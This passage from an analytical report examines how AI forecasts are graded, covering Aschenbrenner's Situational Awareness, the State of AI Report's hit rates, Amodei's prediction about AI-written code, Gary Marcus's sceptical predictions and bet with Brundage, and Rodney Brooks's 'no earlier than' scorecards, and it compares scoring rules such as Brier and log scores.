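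A grader can also choose which of his numbers to check. His yearly rate of tenfold growth, from computing power and algorithms combined, comes to 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4, but his best guess for that period was about 100,000-fold. A grader who checks the yearly rate could therefore find him exactly on track even though growth at that rate would reach only a tenth of his best guess. His stated range, 1,000-fold to a million-fold, includes both totals.

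### Graders with different lists

One reader audited the growth rates in *Situational Awareness* in June 2025, a year after publication. Investment, chip production and electricity use were close to the predicted trends. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 on the predicted trend. The prediction was two to three times too high, but at 3.2-fold growth a year that is a delay of seven to eleven months.

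In March 2026 Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation, *How did Leopold do?*, and left most of the analysis to Anthropic's Claude. The evaluation found that investment and algorithms were ahead of the predictions, test scores were about as expected, and the government's response was behind.

A commenter on Harris's post, Edison, keeps a live scorecard of the essay's predictions. Two years after the essay was published, the scorecard listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track were that AI would outdo college graduates at knowledge work, that effective computing power would keep growing at the predicted rate, and that investment would surge. Aschenbrenner therefore scores three out of four on the predictions with a verdict and three out of eight overall. The outside count of AI 2027's predictions showed the same kind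 of gap. Edison also judged revenue to be well behind the prediction but left it out of the table. Adding it as a miss would change the score on predictions with a verdict to three out of five.

Edison's only "wrong" verdict went to the claim that open-source AI would fade. Edison put the best open models three to six months behind the leading closed ones in mid-2026, so they had not faded. However, the essay's first chapter says only that open source "will have a much harder time competing". Edison graded the broader claim that a careful reader in 2024 would have taken from the essay, because its policy advice depends on that claim. After other readers objected, Edison wondered whether ["right mechanism, wrong conclusion"] was fairer.

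*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) sorts the claims by subject and finds that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track by May 2026, while most of the political ones had not. AI companies had not merged into a government project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls on chips. But some of the political claims were recommendations to the government. A forecast isn't wrong because the government ignored a recommendation, so a grader has to decide whether each sentence was a forecast or a recommendation.

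### Revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026

Graders disagreed about the revenue claim even though it included a number and a date. In the chapter's summary, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI revenue could plausibly reach a $100 billion run rate (annualized revenue) "for companies like Google or Microsoft by ~2026". Later he gave the date as mid-2026, "very naively extrapolating" from OpenAI's revenue, which had been doubling every six months. To show that the figure was within reach, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year.

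His date doesn't follow from his own trend. He assumed a run rate of $10 billion in early 2025. Growing from there to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so the trend reaches $100 billion in autumn 2026. Starting from the last actual figure he had, $2 billion in February 2024, it gets there in December 2026.

Harris at first called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss", because the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. A reader named Linch replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem that bad, especially with three months to go. Harris agreed that the verdict was harsh and changed the wording to say revenue "isn't quite as high", applying a more lenient rule to the same prediction and revenue figure.

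Linch makes a good point about timing. A company that doubles its revenue every six months and reaches $100 billion at the end of June would have been at $71 billion at the end of March, so $60 billion was only slightly behind schedule. The $60 billion figure is more doubtful. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $55 billion combined at the end of March, so neither company could have been near $60 billion alone.

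Later figures allow a grader to reach almost any verdict.

| Whose revenue | Annual rate | Against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | short by a factor of up to 2.5 |
| Anthropic, end of July | over $65 billion | short by a factor of up to 1.5 |
| Anthropic, April to June, accounting revenue × 4 | $46 billion | short by a factor of 2.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, August | $105 billion | passed |
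| All generative AI companies, June | about $175 billion | passed |

The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the accounting revenue from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times a month of subscriptions. For a company growing this fast, that gives a much higher figure than the quarter's accounts. You and Bye add that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the two run rates aren't quite comparable.

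Read strictly, the claim concerned companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, not OpenAI or Anthropic. IANS's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pc to $90 billion* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure business passed $100 billion a year in July. This shouldn't count as a hit, because Azure sells cloud computing of every kind and Aschenbrenner meant revenue from AI products.

If Anthropic counts as a technology giant, the claim is a miss on the date, probably by about half a year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. It would pass $100 billion in mid-December at October's growth rate, or in late January at the average rate since July, though the company warns that growth may slow sharply. The claim is a hit on the amount, to within a factor of two, if the grader uses run rate rather than accounting revenue.

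Aschenbrenner clearly got the direction right, since he expected far faster growth than the 2025 survey's median respondent, who badly underestimated revenue. His underlying trend did even better. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives $64 billion in August 2026 and $81 billion in October, almost exactly Anthropic's figures. This match slightly overstates his accuracy, because the trend was for OpenAI's revenue, which fell behind it. A fast trend is easier to match when it is compared with whichever company is in the lead.

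### Sixty-nine predictions and four hit rates

Since 2018 the State of AI Report has ended each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and graded them in the following edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It gives a partial to a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because the trend came through a different company or a number narrowly missed the threshold. Aschenbrenner's revenue claim would count as a partial for both of these reasons.

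The overall hit rate depends on what a partial is worth:

- 48% if only full hits count (33 of 69)
- 57% if a partial earns half a point (39.5 of 69)
- 59% if partials are left out (33 of 56)
- 67% if partials count as hits (46 of 69)

The authors publish the first two. The choice matters much more for single years.

| Report | Hits, partials, misses | Full hits only | Half credit | Partials left out | Partials as hits |
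|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3, 1, 4 | 38% | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| 2019 | 4, 1, 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| 2020 | 5, 1, 2 | 63% | 69% | 71% | 75% |
| 2021 | 4, 0, 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5, 1, 3 | 56% | 61% | 63% | 67% |
| 2023 | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 40% | 70% |

The State of AI Report's 2025 predictions were its worst of any year if only full hits count. If partial hits also count, they were as good as those of the previous two years and better than those of 2018, 2021 and 2022. Luck is also a plausible explanation for the low number of full hits, since each year has ten predictions or fewer. A forecaster who gets 53% of predictions fully right, as the report did over the earlier years, would get two or fewer out of ten about 4% of the time, and the report has had eight years in which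 this could happen.

One of the five predictions graded as partial hits for 2025 was still unresolved when it was graded. The authors had predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that they graded it before the November vote, when the first half had come true and nobody could yet check the second. Regrading it as a full hit would raise the 2025 figure from 20% to 30%.

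The one-year deadline means that some good predictions count as misses because they came true late. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true too late to count. Counting both as hits would raise the strict rate only from 48% to 51%. The authors defend the deadline by arguing that a forecast should be able to fail by coming true late. That seems right, since without a deadline almost any plausible prediction about AI could eventually count as a hit.

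### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate gives the same credit for easy and hard predictions. The State of AI Report counts as a hit its prediction that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, which DeepSeek's R1 did within three months. It also counts its prediction of limited progress on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments, which a forecast of "no change" would have got right. The report points out that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If informed outsiders would have given each prediction a 10% chance, about seven of the 69 should have come true, and 33 hits is strong evidence of skill. If they would have said 50%, the expected number is 34.5, and 33 hits shows no skill. Nobody recorded what outsiders thought at the time. The report now invites readers to vote on its nine predictions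 for 2027, which could provide a baseline if the votes come in early enough.

The hit rate also doesn't reflect how sure the authors were. If they were 90% sure of every prediction, 33 full hits out of 69 give a Brier score of 0.43 and an average log score of 1.8 bits. If they were 50% sure of each, the same results give 0.25 and 1 bit.

The authors also choose what to predict, and their accuracy varies by subject. In their July 2026 analysis, which covers 57 of the 59 predictions graded by then, they scored, with half credit, 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The industry and research predictions alone would have scored 67%, and the other three subjects together 41%. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so changing one ruling from miss to hit would raise either score by 25 points.

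The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partials with "appropriate suspicion". Some of the hits are also open to question. The report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", and it counts Anthropic's $450 million funding round, though Anthropic also builds and sells AI models. It predicted a settlement between a major site for user-generated content and an AI developer, and it counts a licensing deal between Shutterstock and OpenAI. It predicted that a machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI system, and it counts a paper that cleared a workshop's acceptance threshold before the system's makers withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

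A stricter grader might score all three as partials. That would lower the rate for full hits from 48% to 43%, and the half-credit rate from 57% to 55%. The 67% rate, calculated with partials counted as full hits, would stay the same.

The line between a partial and a miss is also unclear. The State of AI Report, under its own definition, counts a prediction as a partial if it gets the trend right but the company wrong. But it also lists that error as a common cause of its misses, with a prediction about Apple as the main example.

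Outside graders avoid the conflict of interest but have other problems. Edison, who built a website around the scorecard, acknowledged having an interest in people seeing it, and also acknowledged that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade. Outsiders also tend to grade predictions that became famous, so *Situational Awareness* might have had fewer graders if AI progress had stalled in 2024.

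### Why keep such lists

Plain lists take very little work to produce, while Steinhardt's contest needed a platform, prizes and dozens of forecasters to cover four tests. Lists can also cover things that no tournament organiser thought to ask about. The 2020 *State of AI Report* predicted that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, would spread to computer vision, before Google published the paper that confirmed it. It also correctly predicted that Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm would collapse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* makes a similar case for *Situational Awareness*. Most of its technical forecasts were available to anyone who read chip analysts and company presentations, but Aschenbrenner combined them into one story with dates, so that readers could check it.

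The State of AI Report never edits a prediction after publication, gives a reason for every verdict, and keeps its misses on the same scorecard as its hits, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can recalculate the totals. Adding a probability to each prediction would take a few more minutes a year and would let graders use proper scoring rules on the same list.

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
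|---|---|---|
| Date, Aschenbrenner's revenue claim | miss, probably by about half a year | naming a later date |
| Within a factor of two, same claim | hit on Anthropic's run rate; miss on its accounting revenue or on OpenAI's run rate | a number of roughly the right size |
| Direction, same claim | right, against a consensus that was too low | expecting very fast growth |
| Scorecard count, whole essay | 3 of 4 with a verdict, 3 of 5 with revenue added, 3 of 8 overall | whichever claims the grader listed |
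| Full hits only, State of AI Report | 48%; 20% for the 2025 predictions | meeting every condition in the wording |
| Half credit | 57%; 45% for 2025 | the same, with something for near misses |
| Partials left out | 59%; 40% for 2025 | clear successes |
| Partials as hits | 67%; 70% for 2025 | getting the general direction right |

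## Company deadlines and sceptics' denials

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within six months. Just over two months earlier Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, had published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, most of which said that something would not happen or would not change. Amodei missed his deadline, and Marcus counted 16 of his own 17 most confident predictions as correct. Marcus is far ahead on hit rate. Sceptics usually are over a short period, because most things that might happen don't happen in any given year. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

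### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the claim on 10 March 2025, in an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said of a world in which AI writes "90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first forecast came due between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026, though the word "may" makes the second hard to prove wrong.

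Amodei didn't say whose code his prediction covered. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

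Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* about seven months after Amodei made it. He found it false even when read as a claim about Anthropic alone, a reading he considered charitable. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines added to Anthropic's shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but he doubted that many listeners had understood Amodei that way.

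By January 2026, Fortune (2026) considered the claim largely true of Anthropic, which said Claude had written almost all of its new Cowork tool. One product is weak evidence for a whole company, but the timing fits Greenblatt's guess that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months. In most other businesses, AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code.

If we take the middle of Amodei's window, 4.5 months, as his central guess and accept Greenblatt's 9 to 15 months, the date error is between 4.5 and 10.5 months. His forecast is therefore a hit if the scoring rule allows an error of one year, but a miss if it allows only three months. Amodei was right that the share would rise steeply, so he gets full credit under a rule that scores only direction, as would someone who had expected 50% by 2030.

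In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". His claim about code is easily within that margin if it concerns Anthropic, but two years is eight times as long as the three-month window he had given.

Greenblatt also objected to the milestone itself. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, so the share of lines it writes can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40% when, he thought, it was probably writing most of their shared code. Someone who correctly predicted the share could therefore have been badly wrong about how much AI sped up the work.

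### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's larger claim, about "powerful AI", is still open. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt compares several statements of the predicted date. The table adds the confidence Amodei gave in his March 2025 interview.

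| Statement | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | as early as 2026 | "could", though it might "take much longer" |
| Anthropic's recommendations to the White House, March 2025 | late 2026 or 2027 | "could emerge as soon as" |
| The same recommendations | before January 2029 | "will be built during this Administration" |
| Anthropic's blog post about them | late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
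| Amodei's interview, March 2025 | in two to four years | "70 or 80 percent" confidence |

Of these, only the interview includes a number, and it implies a later date than the blog post does. Two to four years from March 2025 is March 2027 to March 2029, so "early 2027" is only the start of that window.

Greenblatt graded the blog post's version and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. He then worked out what an AI would have to do to count:

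- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He will call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. That date allows for a generous reading of "early", and employees of AI companies should be able to judge the milestone, automated AI research.

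Greenblatt's own probability was about 6%. The trend in METR's time horizons pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, at a 50% success rate. To see what Anthropic's date required, he compressed the AI 2027 storyline into about 60% of its original time. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers five times as fast by September 2026 and do nearly all of their work by December. He expected them to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

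Progress since then has probably been faster than Greenblatt expected. He wrote that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about that much. If both figures are right, engineering there sped up by far more than 1.75-fold. The comparison is loose because AI may also have helped with research ideas and the November figure rests on METR's uncertain estimate. Even if progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected, Anthropic may still miss its date.

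Anthropic's 50% forecast loses 1 bit on the log score whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's forecast loses 0.09 bits if it does not arrive and 4.1 bits if it does. Their expected scores are equal if the true chance of arrival is about 23%. Greenblatt warned against concluding much from one failed 50% forecast, and mainly asked that Anthropic admit the error if there is one.

### Choosing a probability after the deadline

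Amodei gave no probability for the deadline on code, so anyone using the Brier or log score has to supply one. They could plausibly argue for any of several numbers.

| Probability of 90% by September 2025 | Reason for reading the claim this way | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | six months was his median | 0.25 | 1.0 bits |
| 65% | Greenblatt's reading, with a median at about 4.5 months | 0.42 | 1.5 bits |
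| 70% | the lower figure he gave for Nobel-level AI in the same interview | 0.49 | 1.7 bits |
| 90% | "three to six months" was an 80% range | 0.81 | 3.3 bits |

The first and last Brier scores are 0.56 apart. On the Olympiad gold medal, the best and worst of four forecasts, from Yudkowsky and the superforecasters, had scores only 0.24 apart. The grader's reading of one sentence can therefore change a score by more than the gap between those two forecasts.

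The grader also knows the result by then. After a miss, a critic will tend to read "I think we'll be there" as 90% and an admirer will tend to read it as 50%. If the claim had come true, the admirer would have preferred the 90% reading, which gives a Brier score of 0.01. A grader could reduce this problem by assigning a probability to each phrase before the deadlines pass and using it whether or not the claim comes true.

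Greenblatt wrote that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. At 65%, Amodei loses 1.5 bits, so Greenblatt must have been giving the claim a somewhat under 30% chance. He had predicted publicly or privately that the claim would fail, but by his own account he was guessing what distribution he would have given. Both probabilities in his calculation therefore date from after the event.

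### Predicting that little will change

Marcus made 17 of his 25 predictions for 2025 with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, from "hallucinations" (false statements that AI presents as fact) to copyright lawsuits. In most of the others, he predicted that something major would not arrive, such as artificial general intelligence or a capable household robot. In December 2025 Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct.

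If "high confidence" meant 90%, about 15 should have come true, and his average Brier score is 0.06. That is very good, but a forecast of "no change" would have scored about as well, as it did against the individuals in the risk tournament. His count also leaves out the eight less confident predictions. One of those was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of big AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose by about two thirds.

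The more serious objection is that the list didn't cover the speed of progress. None of its 17 items included a test score or a revenue figure. Marcus could be right about nearly all of them and still write that many people would agree scaling had reached "diminishing returns", a poor description of a year in which test scores and revenue rose steeply.

But a denial can be valuable when other people are confident of the opposite. Marcus was answering Elon Musk, who had guessed in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In 2025, Musk said this might happen within the year, or else "next year for sure".

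Suppose the disputed event arrives in the tenth year. A sceptic who says "not this year" every January is right nine times out of ten, and an executive who says "this year" every January is right once, though neither has any idea of the date. The log score does at least penalise the sceptic for overconfidence. A sceptic who was 90% sure every year receives an average penalty of 0.47 bits, while one who was 99% sure averages 0.68 bits because the penalty for the tenth year alone is 6.6 bits.

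Marcus wrote that all seven of his core 2024 predictions were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3 model. At his request, a critic regraded them by writing the opposite of each one and judging which version looked truer in hindsight, and gave him 3.25 out of 7. For example, Marcus had expected seven to ten GPT-4-level models, and the critic counted more than twenty. Marcus called the review uncharitable.

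Marcus and the critic disagreed most about "no massive advance", which Marcus had defined as no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The critic marked it false because OpenAI introduced the reasoning models o1 and then o3 in 2024. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick and that it had not come out. On that narrower reading he deserves credit, because in January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would be out before 2025. A forecaster who adopted that figure lost 2.1 bits.

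Marcus has also admitted errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI, and that he had overstated things by calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment. Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026) covers more of his record. It used Claude and ChatGPT to grade 2,218 of his claims and found him right more often than not where the evidence could be checked. Like his own count, it doesn't separate bold claims from safe ones.

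In his predictions for 2026, Marcus again said there would be no artificial general intelligence, this time through 2027. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so rising valuations wouldn't prove him wrong. He predicted that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections, and it was, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. He expected these predictions to be less accurate than the previous year's because the field had become more open to new ideas.

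### Ten tasks at ten to one

Marcus has also made one prediction whose failure everyone would notice. At the end of 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

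An ordinary adult could do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, including writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The last four, which would stretch the most capable people, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Brundage therefore needs at least two of the hardest four even if AI manages the other six. If AI completed seven tasks, it would have changed enormously, but Marcus would still win.

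At these stakes, both men break even on average if Brundage's chance of winning is 10 in 11, or about 91%. The bet looks good to Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is any lower, whether 5% or 85%, and an update to the post warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. The 91% is also an uncertain guide to Brundage's beliefs. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities.

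In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Under the logarithmic score, they lose 0.3 bits if Marcus wins and 2.6 if Brundage wins. If we read Brundage as giving himself a 91% chance, he loses 3.5 bits if Marcus wins and 0.1 if he wins himself. Marcus can't be scored because he never gave a probability.

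The judges have broad discretion and may take months. They must decide what is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 might help Brundage with the discovery task, if the judges count mathematics as science and find that the AI needed little human involvement.

### No earlier than

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are "no earlier than" dates, which mean only that he predicts something will not happen before a given year. Some are "by" dates, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

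A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so if Brooks says "no earlier than 2027", he is right even if the event happens in 2060 or never. He knows this, and guesses that in the 2030s he will be able to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong", although he now considers them wildly optimistic.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. This verdict is stricter than his own notation requires. For example, he had said that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, but 2027 was far too early as a guess about the date.

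In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, ruled on seven more dates between 2026 and 2028 without waiting for them to pass. The six "no earlier than" dates all held, and the one "by" date, for sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, failed. Seven rulings are too few to prove anything about Brooks, but anyone forecasting slow technologies with these two kinds of date would get the same split.

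His hardest case is the driverless taxi. In 2018 he said that no major US city would have a service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people in remote centres still advise cars that get stuck, and in 2018 "driverless" meant that nobody would. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases.

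Brooks has a point, since companies did promise cars that needed no help. He also lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by major executives. The deadlines for 18 of them have passed, and he says none of those forecasts has come true, even late.

But he relaxed the definition for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. For that prediction he now counts services like Waymo's. This makes the prediction more likely to fail, but he still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in one year. If he applied the relaxed definition to both predictions, he would be right about the 50 cities, but his date for the first service would be eight years too late. If "no earlier than 2032" is read as 95% confidence, the penalty for that miss would be 4.3 bits.

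Brooks's one celebrated success also depends on a definition. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as fulfilling it. But he also explains that these models are built from deep neural networks, so a strict grader could say that the next big thing was still deep learning.

### Which predictions people remember

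Jessica Taylor collects and grades AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded twelve predictions about 2025 that were made between 2023 and 2025. Nine overestimated AI, including Amodei's, which she called false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. One was partly right, and Marcus's, that no system would do more than four of the ten tasks, was correct. The twelfth was her own. She had doubted that AI would solve a certain type of word puzzle, but reasoning models did.

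Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The collection is a convenience sample, and few people post that next year will be ordinary. By contrast, the AI Digest survey put the same questions to all its respondents, and its median forecasts for the same year were more often too low than too high. Its respondents were also self-selected, but the survey recorded their forecasts even when they expected nothing remarkable.

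Some of the failed predictions on Taylor's list look better a year later. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which earned him a Brier score of 0.36. The Riemann proof came about eleven months after the deadline. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result in 2050, so McLau's date was much closer, though a different kind of model produced the proof. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% with tools.

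Taylor prefers to choose predictions that come due soon, which also protects people who expect slow progress. Her list for later years includes the view of Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer". If such an AI arrives in 2028, that statement will be wrong by far more than Amodei's was, but it won't count as an error in any yearly review until then. Optimists may do better in her next review. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that AI would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours months before then.

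| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Date, Amodei's claim about code | 4.5 to 10.5 months late at Anthropic; unmet in most other businesses in January 2026 | naming a later date |
| Within one year, same claim | hit at Anthropic | a margin longer than the forecast itself |
| Direction, same claim | right | expecting AI to write much more code |
| Brier score, same claim | 0.25, 0.49 or 0.81, read as 50%, 70% or 90% | a lenient grader |
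| Date, "powerful AI" by early 2027 | open until July 2027 on Greenblatt's terms | nothing yet |
| Hit count, Marcus's predictions for 2025 | 16 of 17 at high confidence | expecting little to change in a year |
| Threshold, Marcus against Brundage | open; Marcus wins with up to seven tasks done | a high bar |
| Brooks's seven early rulings | six of six "no earlier than" dates held; the one "by" date failed | naming no latest date |
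| Date, Brooks on driverless taxis | open, or eight years too late if Waymo counts | a strict definition |
| Direction, Taylor's twelve predictions | nine expected too much | staying silent when expecting little |
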